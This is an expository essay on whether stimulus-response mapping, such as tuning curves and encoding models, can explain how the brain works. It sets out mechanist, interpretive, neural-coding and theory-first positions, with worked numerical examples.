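# Can Mapping Stimuli to Responses Explain a Complex System? The Case of Neuroscience

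## What stimulus-response mapping is and what is in dispute

Much of neuroscience rests on experiments in which a researcher presents stimuli to an animal, records the activity of its neurons, and works out which stimuli change which neurons' activity, and by how much. The result is a stimulus-response mapping, a measured or fitted rule that gives a system's response to each stimulus without stating how the system produces it. The textbook chapter *Principles of perceptual representation* defines a neural representation as the set of such rules for a population of neurons, partly because no other kind of published data is as abundant. Neuroscientists largely agree on how to make these mappings but disagree about how much understanding they provide.

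### Neurons, spikes and receptive fields

A neuron is a cell specialised for electrical signalling. It receives signals from other neurons through synapses, junctions that sit mostly on a branching tree of fibres called dendrites, and sends signals to other neurons through a long fibre called the axon. A typical cortical neuron receives input through thousands of synapses. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 70 millivolts negative relative to the fluid around it. Input from other cells shifts this voltage, and if it rises past a threshold, the neuron produces a spike, a swing of roughly 100 millivolts that lasts about a millisecond and travels down the axon without weakening. These figures come from *Theoretical Neuroscience* (Dayan and Abbott, 2000), a standard textbook. Because spikes look much alike, researchers usually ignore their shape and count them. The number of spikes per second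 is the firing rate.

A neuron in the visual system responds to light in only a small part of the scene, called its receptive field. Across the senses, the term means the region of stimulus space in which a stimulus changes the neuron's firing. According to Dayan and Abbott's chapter *Neural Encoding II* (2000), receptive fields in the monkey's visual cortex range from about a tenth of a degree across near the centre of gaze to several degrees in the periphery. Extra light raises the firing rate in some patches of the field and darkness raises it in others, and the layout of these patches determines which shapes drive the cell.

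### Measuring a tuning curve

Suppose an experimenter has found the receptive field of a cell in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. She picks one variable, such as the orientation of a bar of light, and holds everything else about the bar fixed. She shows the bar at one angle many times and counts the spikes on each trial, because the count varies with arousal, attention and the cell's own chemistry. The average count divided by the duration of a trial is the cell's average firing rate at that angle. She repeats this for a range of angles, and the graph of average firing rate against angle is the cell's tuning curve.

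Researchers usually fit a smooth function through the points. A common choice for orientation is a bell curve on top of a constant background:

f(θ) = b + A·exp(−(θ − θ₀)²/2σ²)

Here θ is the angle of the bar, θ₀ the angle that drives the cell best (its preferred orientation), b the background rate, A the height of the bump above background, and σ its width. Take b = 5 and A = 40 spikes per second, θ₀ = 90° and σ = 20°. At 90° the exponential equals 1 and the cell fires at 45 spikes per second. At 110° the bar is one σ away from the preferred angle, the exponential falls to about 0.61, and the rate is about 29. At 150° the bar is three σ away and the rate is about 5, barely above background. Real cells can respond much like this. Dayan and Abbott fit a cat V1 neuron with a peak of 52.14 spikes per second and a width of 14.73°, without needing a background term. They applied the same method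 to movement, fitting a cell in a monkey's motor cortex with a cosine of the animal's reach direction.

The fitted curve also predicts responses to angles that were not shown. At 97°, the example cell should fire at about 43 spikes per second. This is an average over many trials, and strictly it holds only for the kind of bar used in the experiment. People often go further and take the cell's firing to indicate a 90° edge in whatever scene the animal is viewing. *Neurophysiology practice and the complexity of sensory cortex* points out that this interpretation assumes something about untested stimuli, and describes a way to check the assumption by estimating tuning from responses to naturalistic images.

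Even if the curve held for every scene, it would still leave out the cell's inputs. The example cell might owe its selectivity to the spatial arrangement of the fibres that excite it, to inhibition from its neighbours, or to both, and the formula would be the same. These inputs matter because a cortical neuron is connected mainly to other neurons and has no direct access to the bar. *Functional Connectivity and Tuning Curves in Populations of Simultaneously Recorded Neurons* (2012) starts from this premise. It treats most neurons' tuning as a by-product of input from other cells, and compares how well spikes can be predicted from outside variables, from the activity of other recorded neurons, and from both. The curve also leaves out the cell's output connections and whether anything the animal does depends on its spikes.

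### From curves to encoding models

A tuning curve is the simplest kind of encoding model, a statistical model that predicts neural responses from stimuli. It is limited because it has only one variable, whereas a photograph has thousands. In *Models of Neuronal Stimulus-Response Functions*, Meyer, Williamson and colleagues (2017) say that measuring the response to every possible input would characterise a neuron completely, but that there are far too many inputs to do this. For example, an image of eight by eight pixels, each either black or white, has 2⁶⁴ versions, and showing each of them once at seven or eight images a second would take nearly 80 billion years. Researchers therefore show a sample of images and fit a model that predicts the responses to the others.

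The classic model of this sort has two stages. A linear filter multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight (with a separate weight for each recent moment if the image moves) and adds up the products. A fixed nonlinear function then turns the sum into a firing rate, typically by setting negative values to zero, since a firing rate cannot be negative. The model is written r = F(k·s), where r is the firing rate, s the stimulus, k the filter and F the nonlinearity. For example, a cell might receive light from three adjacent strips, with weights −1, 2 and −1, and fire 20 spikes per second for each unit of a positive sum. Light of brightness 1 on the middle strip alone gives a sum of 2 and a rate of 40 spikes per second. The same light on all three strips gives a sum of 0, and on the left strip alone it gives −1, so the cell does not fire in either case. This cell detects a thin line and ignores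 uniform brightness, much as many cells in the retina respond to a spot but not to an evenly lit wall. Experimenters often find a real cell's filter by showing random flicker and averaging the stimuli that came just before each spike.

Linear-nonlinear models are easy to interpret because the filter is a picture of what drives the cell. But Virgili and Marre (2025), in *Retinal processing of natural scenes*, explain that the fitted filter changes with the set of stimuli used to estimate it, and that models of this type fail to generalise to natural scenes even in the retina. The usual remedy is to let the model learn its own intermediate quantities. In Virgili and Marre's notation, the response becomes r = φ(Σ K_c ψ_c(x)), where each ψ_c is a nonlinear transformation of the image x, the K_c are weights on those transformations, and φ is a final nonlinearity. In a deep neural network, the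 transformations are themselves stacks of filters and nonlinearities, all fitted together to the recordings. Prediction improves, often by a lot, but the final weights no longer apply to pixels, so we can't see what the cell responds to just by looking at them.

Decoding runs in the other direction, from neural activity back to the stimulus or some other variable. One neuron is seldom enough for this. The example V1 cell fires at 29 spikes per second for a bar at either 70° or 110°, so telling the two apart requires a second cell with a different preferred angle. Successful decoding shows that some information is present in a brain area. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) think it shows little else, writing in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* that it "reveals the products, not the process of brain computation". For example, a decoder can use activity in the retina to tell one particular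 photograph of a cat from one particular photograph of a dog, but nobody concludes from this that the retina recognises animals.

### How researchers score a model

A model with enough adjustable parameters can reproduce the data it was fitted to and still fail to predict new data. The standard safeguard is to fit the model to part of the data and test it on the rest. In cross-validation, researchers divide the recordings into segments, test the model on each segment after fitting it to the others, and average the scores.

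Kriegeskorte and Douglas distinguish between testing a fitted model on new measurements of the same stimuli, on new stimuli of the same sort, and on stimuli of a different sort. They hold that a test supports claims about a model only for the range of stimuli it covered. Success on the first test supports no claim about natural vision in general. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, used the third and hardest test. They fitted a deep network to activity in mouse visual cortex using only natural videos, then tested it on drifting gratings, flashing dots and other artificial patterns absent from the training data.

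A neuron's response to the same stimulus varies from trial to trial, so even a perfect model of the average will miss individual responses, and a raw score makes every model look worse than it is. To correct for this, experimenters show each test stimulus several times. The variation between repeats estimates the noise, and the remaining variation is in principle predictable. Suppose a cell's responses have a total variance of 10, of which 4 is variation between repeats. That leaves 6 for a model to explain. If the model's mean squared error is 5.5, then 4 of that is unavoidable noise and 1.5 is the model's own error, so the model has captured 1 − 1.5/6, or 75%, of the explainable variance. Without the correction, its score would be 1 − 5.5/10, or 45%.

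Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025), in *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, applied this measure to mouse V1, using 500 test images shown up to ten times each. A linear-nonlinear model captured 0.31 of the explainable variance and a four-layer network captured 0.73. Both scores are averages over the 14,504 neurons, about half of the 29,608 recorded, that responded reliably to repeated images.

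Another common measure is the noise-corrected correlation, which divides the correlation between predicted and recorded responses by the highest correlation the noise would allow. In *Using deep learning to reveal the neural code for images* (2017), a network's predictions correlated at 0.56 with firing rates in primary visual cortex, or 66% of the maximum of 0.851. This 0.66 is not comparable with the 0.73 above, because a correlation must be squared to give an approximate share of variance, which here is about 0.44.

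### What is in dispute

Even a model that perfectly predicted the response to every conceivable stimulus would not settle the dispute, which depends on the differences between description, prediction, explanation and understanding, terms people tend to confuse. A description records what a system does. A prediction states what it will do in cases nobody has measured yet. An explanation gives the reason it does so, either by showing how its parts produce the response or by showing why a system with that job would respond that way. Understanding belongs to a person rather than a model, and a person has it when they can use an explanation to reason about unfamiliar cases, such as what would happen if one of the parts failed. These definitions of explanation and understanding are rough, and part of the dispute is over them.

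Dayan and Abbott make a similar distinction in their preface. Descriptive models characterise what neurons do, and their main purpose is "to describe phenomena not to explain them". Mechanistic models address how nervous systems operate, and interpretive models address why they operate as they do. The review *Computational neuroscience* (2020) divides the field in much the same way and classes linear filters and decoding algorithms as descriptive.

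Another set of distinctions comes from David Marr, who studied vision at MIT in the 1970s. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) lists four nearly independent levels at which one has to understand the nervous system. His later book *Vision* has the three that became standard. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves, such as finding the edges of objects in a pattern of light. The algorithmic level concerns the procedure, which might be to compare brightness on either side of a line at every angle and keep the largest difference. The implementation level concerns the cells and synapses that carry out the procedure. A tuning curve measures part of the implementation, and much of the dispute is about whether anyone can work upward from it to the procedure and the problem.

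The question has two parts. The first is whether a mapping could *constitute* understanding, or whether a researcher who knew every neuron's response to every stimulus would still have something left to understand about how the system works. The second is whether mapping *leads to* understanding, so that people who measure responses tend to arrive at explanations they would otherwise have missed. One can firmly answer no to the first and still answer yes to the second. The answer to the first depends largely on what one takes understanding to be, and the answer to the second depends on the method's track record. Both questions now arise for trained artificial networks as well. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), research on the units of vision models has followed a path very like that of neuroscience.

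The most generous position on whether a mapping can constitute understanding is that anyone who has built a working model of a thing understands it. Virgili and Marre trace this view to the eighteenth-century philosopher Vico, but they doubt it. Mechanists reply that a model which merely fits the responses restates what needs explaining, and *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) warns that neuroscience could end up exchanging one black box, the brain, for another of similar complexity. Others object to the length of such models. *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, an April 2026 essay in The Transmitter, argues that understanding lies in theories compressed enough for a person to work through mentally.

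Researchers disagree about whether mapping stimuli to responses can explain a system. Those who put theory first hold that response data need a prior hypothesis about what the system is for. The cognitive scientist Shimon Edelman, following Marr, regards such a hypothesis as the only thing that can guide the inquiry. Defenders of mapping point to its record, usually starting with Hubel and Wiesel's discovery of orientation-selective cells. In *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, Whittington and Dorrell (2026) present a recent version of this defence. They argue that a few simple biological constraints, together with the demands of a task, narrow the possible algorithms enough to predict the tuning of single neurons. Sceptics doubt that responses alone, however many are collected, can identify the mechanism that produces them, and want experiments that alter the system's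 parts.

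## The case that a tuning curve describes and does not explain

Critics who deny that a tuning curve can explain anything by itself make two objections. Philosophers who call themselves mechanists object that the curve leaves out the parts that produce the response. The neuroscientist Romain Brette (2019), in *Neural coding*, objects to his colleagues treating the curve as a code that the brain reads. These objections are independent, since someone could believe that neurons carry codes and still want to know what machinery produces them.

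### What the mechanists require

A mechanism, in this literature, is a set of parts whose activities and organisation together produce the behaviour to be explained. The philosopher Carl Craver developed this account for neuroscience in a 2006 article and a 2007 book, *Explaining the Brain*. Kaplan and Craver turned it into a requirement for explanatory models in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011). The variables in the model must correspond to components, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies among those variables, which may be mathematical, must correspond to causal relations among the components. They call this requirement model-to-mechanism mapping, or 3M. On their view, a model that fails it only redescribes the phenomenon, even if it fits every measurement.

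Mechanists ask for so much because accurate prediction does not require an explanation. A falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it, and Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets while being wrong about how they move. Mechanists also care about control. Someone who knows the parts of a system knows where to intervene in it. The V1 tuning curve in the previous section gives the firing rate for a bar at 97°, but it does not show what would happen if a drug blocked inhibition from neighbouring cells.

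Craver calls incomplete explanations "mechanism sketches" and warns that words like "encode", "represent", "activate", "inhibit" and "process" can hide their gaps. He accepts these words as placeholders for future work. He objects when people treat "this cell encodes orientation" as a finished explanation, although nobody has specified what the cell or its inputs do.

The requirement is stricter in some versions than in others. Kaplan (2011), in *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience*, holds that models explain *to the extent that* they describe the responsible mechanism, so a model can explain a little. Kaplan and Craver's joint paper omits that qualification, and its formulation could be read as requiring every variable to have a counterpart in the brain. They probably intended something closer to the graded reading, since elsewhere in the paper, in a passage Lauren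 Ross quotes, they grant explanatory force to models that reveal a mechanism's causal structure "however dimly".

### A formula for the retina

One of their main examples comes from the retina. Retinal ganglion cells collect signals that originate in many light receptors and send them to the brain through the optic nerve. In 1953 Stephen Kuffler described their receptive fields as two concentric zones with opposite effects. In an ON-centre cell, light in the middle raises the firing rate and light in the surrounding ring lowers it. In 1965 Robert Rodieck gave this arrangement a formula, the difference of Gaussians:

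F(x, y) = (A₁/2πσ₁²)·exp(−(x² + y²)/2σ₁²) − (A₂/2πσ₂²)·exp(−(x² + y²)/2σ₂²)

F is the cell's sensitivity to light at the point (x, y), where x and y are measured from the middle of the receptive field. The first term is a narrow hill of width σ₁ and total strength A₁, from which the formula subtracts a broader hill of width σ₂ and total strength A₂. Used as the cell's linear filter, F gives a predicted response to any pattern of light.

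With A₁ = 100 and A₂ = 80 spikes per second, σ₁ = 0.1° and σ₂ = 0.3°, a round spot of brightness 1 in the middle of the field raises the firing rate by about 35 spikes per second if its radius is 0.1°. At a radius of 0.23° the increase is about 73, because the spot covers most of the centre and little of the surround. At 1° it covers both, and the increase drops to about 20. Real ganglion cells behave similarly. Researchers have tried the formula on spots, moving bars and striped gratings, and have extended it to cells in the thalamus, the next stage on the way to the cortex. For one common class of ganglion cell, the formula works well when the pattern changes slowly, at two to four cycles a second.

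Kaplan and Craver accept all this and still count the formula as a summary. In the formula, a wide spot drives the cell less than a medium one because the negative hill is broader than the positive one. But Rodieck's method finds the width of that hill by measuring how the cell responds to light, so this answer restates the observation in a more compact form. σ₂ does not refer to a cell or a synapse. The same equation would fit whether the subtraction came from horizontal cells, which link neighbouring receptors sideways, from amacrine cells deeper in the retina, or from both. Kaplan and Craver would turn the summary into an explanation by adding the shapes of the neurons and their synaptic connections, and perhaps how those connections develop.

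A tuning curve can do more than restate old measurements. A formula fitted to responses to spots can predict responses to gratings, which shows that one rule covers both kinds of stimulus but does not explain why that rule holds.

### The nerve impulse before and after ion channels

The mechanists' best-known historical example is a much richer model than a tuning curve. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the spike, based on experiments on the giant axon of the squid. The central one adds up the electric currents through the cell's membrane:

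I = C·dV/dt + g_K·n⁴·(V − E_K) + g_Na·m³h·(V − E_Na) + g_L·(V − E_L)

Here I is the total current, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and V is the voltage across it. The remaining terms are the flows of potassium, sodium and a small leak. Each flow equals a maximum conductance g, times the fraction of that conductance currently available, times the difference between the voltage and the level E at which that flow stops. The variables n, m and h lie between 0 and 1 and change at rates that depend on the voltage. When the voltage rises, m grows quickly and sodium rushes in, which raises the voltage further. Then h falls, which shuts off the sodium, and n grows, which lets potassium out, so the voltage drops back. Solving the equations reproduces the shape of the spike.

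Hodgkin and Huxley did not know why the conductances changed with voltage. They chose the powers and the rate functions to fit the currents they had measured. Researchers began to work out the details only in the 1970s. The details involve ion channels, which are proteins that form pores in the membrane and open or close as the voltage changes. Some of the fitted terms then acquired a physical meaning. The fourth power of n, for instance, corresponds to the four subunits of a potassium channel, each of which responds to voltage.

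According to mechanists, the 1952 model was at best a sketch and became explanatory once the channels filled its gaps. Craver and Jim Bogen have gone further and called the original merely phenomenal, meaning that it described the behaviour but not the mechanism underneath. People who fit curves can take some hope from this history, since the equation became explanatory without changing. On the 3M view, a model's explanatory force comes from what scientists can match to its symbols, so a summary made today might become an explanation when someone finds the parts.

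Other philosophers, including Arnon Levy and James Woodward, think the 1952 model already explained the spike by tracing it to changes in how easily sodium and potassium cross the membrane. They treat what causes those changes as a further question, which is explained by the channels. Levy adds that leaving out the channels is an advantage, since the same account then covers neurons with quite different molecular parts. Their reading seems better, because the capacitance and the two ionic currents were physical quantities, and Hodgkin and Huxley had separated the currents by intervening, holding the voltage fixed and replacing the sodium in the surrounding fluid. But this does little to show that a tuning curve explains, because its width and peak have no such counterparts in the cell.

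### Explaining a response by what it is good for

Chirimuuta (2013), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, agrees that describing is not explaining but denies that an explanation has to map a system's parts. She points out that Kaplan cites the preface of Dayan and Abbott's textbook for the difference between descriptive and mechanistic models, but omits the textbook's third category, interpretive models, which address why a system behaves as it does. In her view, interpretive models can leave out the biophysics and still explain the behaviour by showing that it is an efficient way to process information.

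Her clearest example is the Gabor function, a standard description of receptive fields in V1. It multiplies a wave by a bell curve, which gives a few parallel light and dark stripes that fade out with distance. None of its parameters refers to a part of a neuron or a circuit, so it fails 3M completely. However, the engineer Dennis Gabor derived the function in 1946 from a problem about signals. A detector that responds to a shorter stretch of a signal measures more precisely when something happened, but less precisely at what frequency. The spread in time multiplied by the spread in frequency can never be less than 1/4π, and Gabor's function, in its full form with both a sine and a cosine part, reaches that minimum. In 1985 John Daugman applied the result to vision, replacing time with position and frequency with the fineness of stripes.

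The proposed explanation is that V1 cells have striped, elongated receptive fields because such fields give the best joint measurement of where a pattern is and how fine it is. It implies that if V1 had no use for information about fineness, its receptive fields should have a different shape, one that measures position alone as precisely as possible. Chirimuuta argues that this makes the account explanatory by the mechanists' own standard, since they accept Woodward's view that an explanation shows how things would have differed under other conditions. She notes that theorists have given similar accounts of retinal ganglion cells, whose receptive fields the difference of Gaussians models. Neighbouring points in a natural scene tend to be about equally bright, so a cell that subtracts the brightness of its surroundings avoids repeating what its neighbours have sent.

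Her longer case is normalisation. A V1 cell that prefers vertical bars responds less to a vertical bar when a horizontal bar lies across it, although the input it receives from the thalamus should be the same. In 1992 David Heeger accounted for this by dividing each cell's drive by the summed drive of the local population:

R = E/(σ² + ΣE)

If the constant σ² is 10 and a vertical bar gives our cell a drive E of 40 but leaves its neighbours silent, the response R is 40/50, or 0.8. Adding a horizontal bar that gives the neighbours 50 units of drive lowers the response to 40/100, or 0.4. In 1994 Heeger and Matteo Carandini proposed that a form of inhibition that depends on the transmitter GABA performs the division. But when experimenters blocked GABA in V1, the suppression remained.

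By the mechanists' standard, this was only a sketch of an explanation, and the first attempt to complete it had failed. But in 2012 Carandini and Heeger reported that the same equation fitted the sense of smell in invertebrates, the retina, the auditory cortex and the effects of attention, apparently with different biophysics in different places. They concluded that these systems share a computation but not a mechanism. Chirimuuta infers that more biological detail would make this explanation worse, because people who focused on how the circuits differ would miss what they have in common.

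Chirimuuta's argument succeeds against the claim that only models of parts explain. Craver's 2007 book had already allowed for other kinds of explanation, so her argument mainly challenges Kaplan's stronger position. It gives less support to the view that a tuning curve explains. In the Gabor case, the explanation comes from the theorem about uncertainty and the assumption that V1 needs both kinds of information. Neither came from the fitted curve, which only describes what is to be explained. An appeal to efficiency can also be too easy to make. Chirimuuta's list of the functions that researchers have proposed for normalisation includes raising sensitivity, sharpening tuning, helping with decoding, telling stimuli apart, picking the strongest response and reducing redundancy. The equation's fit alone cannot show which of these functions accounts for normalisation. Brun, in *How do Computational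 Models in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences Explain?*, compares several accounts of this sort with the mechanists' and finds that many of them, though not all, can meet the same criteria as causal explanations.

### A looser kind of mapping

One can also answer the mechanists by keeping their requirement but relaxing what counts as a correspondence. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, do this mainly to defend deep neural networks, whose units look little like real neurons. They point out that experimenters simplify too, since an average firing rate leaves out nearly all the chemistry of the cell. If such rates are detailed enough to be evidence about a mechanism, a model whose units have firing rates may be detailed enough to describe one.

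To keep this from justifying any model at all, they add two conditions and call the result 3M++. The model has to be runnable, meaning that it performs the task on new inputs of the kind the animal receives. A model of object recognition, for example, must take in pixels and produce categories. A diagram with one box for each visual area, which is often accepted as a mechanism in biology, could not categorize a photograph. A tuning curve could not either, although a bank of filters fitted to V1 could be the first stage of a model that does.

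The other condition concerns how to compare the model with a brain. No two monkeys have the same neurons, and even in one animal, hippocampal cells that fire at particular locations can switch to different locations over time. So predicting a neuron's activity in one monkey from recordings in another requires some transformation between them, such as a weighted combination of many cells. Cao and Yamins propose that researchers may map a model to an animal using the same class of transformations that is good enough to map one animal's brain area to another's.

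This is a sensible standard for scoring models, since nobody should expect a network to resemble a monkey more closely than another monkey does. It is less clear whether it preserves Kaplan and Craver's demand for dependencies that match causal relations. A model that runs successfully has enough causal structure to do the task, but a different structure might do it equally well, and a close match between responses does not by itself rule that out. In any case, the revised requirement helps the case for whole networks that process and categorise images, but not for a single tuning curve.

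### Brette's objection to neural codes

Brette accepts that firing rates vary with stimuli. He objects when neuroscientists go on to write that a neuron "encodes" orientation and that other areas "read" or "decode" the result, because this turns a correlation that holds under certain experimental conditions into a working part of a theory of the brain. *Neural coding*, his reply to commentaries on an article that made this case earlier in 2019, describes the picture he thinks lies behind such language. A bureaucrat receives an image, fills in a form headed "orientation" and passes the form to the next desk, where another bureaucrat reads it and fills in another.

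A tuning curve shows only the effect of the property the experimenter chose to vary. Brette's example is the lateral superior olive, a group of cells in the brainstem. Their firing rate rises or falls steadily with the difference in loudness between the two ears, and for decades the accepted view was that the cells encode this difference by subtracting one ear's signal from the other's. The same cells also respond to differences in arrival time, to overall loudness and to the mix of frequencies, so the rate alone could not give another cell the loudness difference. Then in 2018 Tom Franken and colleagues found that earlier experimenters had been recording from local cells by mistake. They had missed the principal cells, which send signals on to other areas, because those cells fire only briefly. Brette argues that the accepted view was so persuasive because it described the cells as encoding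 a property. A defender could reply that better sampling exposed the mistake, and that encoding models with thousands of variables depend less on any one choice. This part of the critique does apply more strongly to single-variable curves than to those later models.

A further problem is that only the experimenter has the curve. It collects one neuron's responses to many stimuli, while at any moment the brain has many neurons' responses to one stimulus. Brette's blog post *Some propositions for future spatial hearing research (II)* shows how easily people confuse the two. When curves differ in height, the most active cell in a population may not be the one whose preferred stimulus is present, though it seems obvious that it must be. The V1 cell described earlier prefers 90° and fires at 45 spikes per second for a bar at that angle. A neighbour with a curve of the same width might prefer 110°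 and peak at 105. For a bar at 90° the neighbour would fire at about 66, so it would be the more active of the two even though the bar is not at its preferred angle. Brette describes auditory nerve recordings with this pattern, in which each fibre has its own preferred frequency, yet different tones can produce the largest response at the same place.

Defenders can answer that the brain might use the whole pattern of activity instead of the most active cell. Brette replies that many sensory neurons adapt, firing less and less while a stimulus stays constant, so the same firing rate can correspond to different stimuli at different times. Information theorists describe this as an improvement in the code, but only someone who knows how the code has changed can benefit from it. The experimenter knows because she controls the stimulus. Cells further along have no independent access to the stimulus,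 so anyone who claims that they decode the signal has to explain how they adjust to the changing code. Two of the commentators, Mirski and Bickhard, argue more generally that a code needs an interpreter who already knows both the symbols and what they stand for, and that an interpreter inside the head would itself need explaining.

Brette's last complaint is that a tuning curve represents the animal as a device with an input and an output. Outside the laboratory, an animal's movements change what it senses next, and its brain is active without any stimulus. He illustrates the danger with an office car park that has ten spaces for twelve employees. The boss always arrives early, always finds a space, and tells the latecomers to get up earlier. His advice fits the data, because early arrival correlates with finding a space, and any one employee who starts coming earlier will find one. But if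 they all come earlier, two will still have nowhere to park.

This goes beyond the usual warning about correlation and causation, because an experiment would support the boss's claim. Changing one part while holding the rest fixed can give a true answer about that part but a false idea of the system. Brette wants an account of the whole loop instead. When a muscle stretches, a sensory neuron fires and excites a motor neuron, which makes the muscle contract. To explain why the limb stays in position, one can show that the neurons and the muscle together settle into a stable state, without looking for a code for stretch or a neuron that performs a subtraction. On this point he is closer to the mechanists than his rhetoric suggests, since they include organisation in their definition of a mechanism.

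He also concedes that loops do not explain everything. A cat can turn its eyes towards a click that lasts a ten-thousandth of a second. The click is over before the cat can move, so the cat cannot be locating it by adjusting its position until the sound is equally loud in both ears. After the click ends, something in the cat must still depend on where it came from.

### The heart and running speed

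Several of Brette's commentators defended coding. Two of them, Schultz and Gava, modestly defined a neural code as just the set of rules by which sensory events map on to neuronal activity. The heart illustrates the problem with such a modest definition. It also contains cells that produce electrical spikes, and they fire faster when an animal runs. An experimenter with a treadmill could plot their firing rate against running speed, fit a smooth curve, test it on new data and decode the animal's speed from its heartbeat.

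Schultz and Gava do not accept that heart cells encode running speed. They argue that this is not a "reasonable coding analysis" because it fails to pick out the appropriate variables. Brette replies that the dispute is about what makes an analysis reasonable, and that their definition does not help answer that question. His argument is stronger. The shape and accuracy of the two tuning curves do not distinguish the heart from V1. We can distinguish them by what their spikes do, since those in the heart make muscle contract and those in V1 go to areas that guide what the animal sees and does. But then the claim that V1 encodes orientation depends on facts about its outputs that a tuning curve does not contain.

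Early in the twentieth century, Edgar Adrian showed that spikes become more frequent as a stimulus gets stronger. The commentator Garson argued that Adrian could hardly have framed the question without the idea of a code. Brette answers that meteorologists relate air pressure to rain without supposing that one encodes the other. Huetz and colleagues defended the code by pointing out that electrical stimulation of the auditory nerve makes people hear sounds. This shows that neural activity has effects, which Brette never denied, but it leaves open whether the activity works as a code.

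Barack and Jaegle raised a point that is harder for Brette to answer. They wrote that a system can be circular overall even when the relation between each pair of its elements is simple and one-way. Brette replied with the example of three gears that all touch one another. Any two of them would turn together, but the three lock. Gears can turn only if they can be painted in two colours so that no two touching gears match. The example shows that studying pairs in isolation misleads, but not that pairwise relations leave something out, because a complete list of which gears touch is enough to apply the colouring rule. Barack and Jaegle could therefore accept the example and keep their position.

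The remaining disagreement is partly about where in the nervous system it makes sense to speak of a code. Stevan Harnad thought it harmless to do so along the sensory pathways, and Brette partly agrees. The optic nerve is a bottleneck between the eye and the brain, so it makes sense to ask how much information passes through it and how much of that is redundant. But Brette thinks the idea fails deeper in the brain, where the supposed message is a category such as "tree" that may not exist ready-made in the world.

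### What a cell represents

Philosophers of mind reach a related conclusion by a different route, often using the example of the frog. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described cells in the frog's retina that respond to small dark objects moving across the field of view. A fly makes these cells fire, but so does a dark pellet, and the frog will snap at either. In a pond, the cells' firing correlates equally with flies, food, small moving specks and a certain pattern of light on the retina, because these usually occur together. An experimenter can separate some of them in the laboratory and learn that the cell responds to pellets. That does not settle whether the cell represents specks, or represents flies and sometimes fires in error, because the tuning curve is the same in both cases.

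Behaviour alone does not settle the matter either. The commentator Gallistel argues that animals that navigate by the sun must subtract the sun's current direction from their intended course, so their brains must encode both angles. Brette replies that such evidence shows only that the animal behaves *as if* it did the subtraction. He does not reject representation altogether, and is drawn to another commentator Paul Cisek's proposal that the relevant neural activity "doesn't describe the world but instead mediates interaction with it". On that view, what the frog's cell represents depends on what the rest of the frog does with the cell's spikes, and further recording from the same cell will not reveal it.

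## The case that theory must come first

A researcher who wants to find out what the frog does with those spikes has to decide where to look next, and cannot decide that from a table of stimuli and firing rates alone. People who put theory first think this is a general problem. They hold that without a hypothesis about what a system is for, someone with a stimulus-response mapping has no way to choose the next measurement and no claim that a measurement could refute. A fitted curve can mispredict a new response, but the usual remedy is to fit a better curve. The misprediction does not count against any idea about the system, because the curve did not express one.

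### Feathers and flight

David Marr gave this position its best-known analogy in *Vision*. He compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying a bird's flight through feathers alone, and concluded, "It just cannot be done." In his view, the shape of a feather makes sense only once one understands aerodynamics. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, 2017) extends the comparison, pointing out that bats fly without feathers, that birds can fly without flapping, and that someone who had examined only an ostrich feather would be unlikely to conclude that flight exists.

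They advise analysing an animal's natural behaviour in detail, breaking it into component processes, and only then looking for those processes in the brain. Research on weakly electric fish shows how this approach can change what experimenters find. These fish locate objects in the dark by sensing distortions in their own electric field. Experimenters typically studied them by distorting the field across the whole body. The neurons responded, and the experimenters could have kept mapping those responses indefinitely. But prey distorts the field at one small spot, and the fish treat whole-body distortions as signals from other fish. Researchers fully understood this only after they had tracked hunting fish in three dimensions and computed the signal that reached the brain during the chase. When they switched to small local distortions, they found a filtering system in the hindbrain that handles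 the two kinds of signal differently.

Even a tiny black-and-white image has more possible versions than anyone could show, so researchers always have to choose their stimuli. In this case, they chose better once they learned what the fish was doing. A defender of mapping might say that a wider range of stimuli would have turned up the same system. Perhaps it would, but researchers would still have had to choose that range.

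Krakauer and colleagues use mirror neurons to show how a mapping can leave a claim untested. These cells in the monkey's premotor cortex fire both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches another individual perform it. Many researchers inferred that the cells let the monkey understand what the other individual intends. Krakauer and colleagues object that the experiments included no independent behavioural test of whether the monkey understood anything. Without such a test, the matching responses could occur whether or not the monkey understands, and recording more of them would not settle the question. The evidence gathered so far from human patients does not support the inference.

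Krakauer and colleagues use sound localisation as their example of theory succeeding. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed a procedure by which an animal could locate a sound from the difference in its arrival time at the two ears. Signals from each ear travel along fibres that delay them by different amounts, to a row of cells that fire only when signals from both ears arrive together. A sound from the left reaches the left ear first, so it activates the cell where the left ear's signal has been delayed longer. The position of the active cell indicates the direction of the sound. Decades later, experimenters looked for such delay lines and coincidence detectors in barn owls and largely found them. Krakauer and colleagues find it hard to imagine that recording and staining would have led to such a complete account without the theory.

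They add that gerbils locate sounds by a different algorithm. This limits Marr's argument, because owls and gerbils have the same problem to solve, and a researcher who had analysed only the problem could not have known which solution either animal used. Researchers learned what to look for in the owl by analysing the task, but they had to study its neurons to find out whether it was there.

### What a description is for

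Levenstein, Alvarez and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience*, defend a milder position, which grew out of a 2019 workshop in San Antonio. They divide theories much as Dayan and Abbott divide models, using "normative" instead of "interpretive" for theories that answer a "why" question. But they apply the labels to uses of a model, not the model itself, so the Hodgkin-Huxley equations can serve as a mechanistic account of the spike even though Hodgkin and Huxley offered them as "an empirical description" of changes in permeability.

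On this account, nobody measures without a theory. A researcher who plots a hippocampal cell's firing against a rat's position has already assumed that position matters. Researchers can therefore choose only whether to state their assumptions. This claim is weaker than Marr's and harder to deny.

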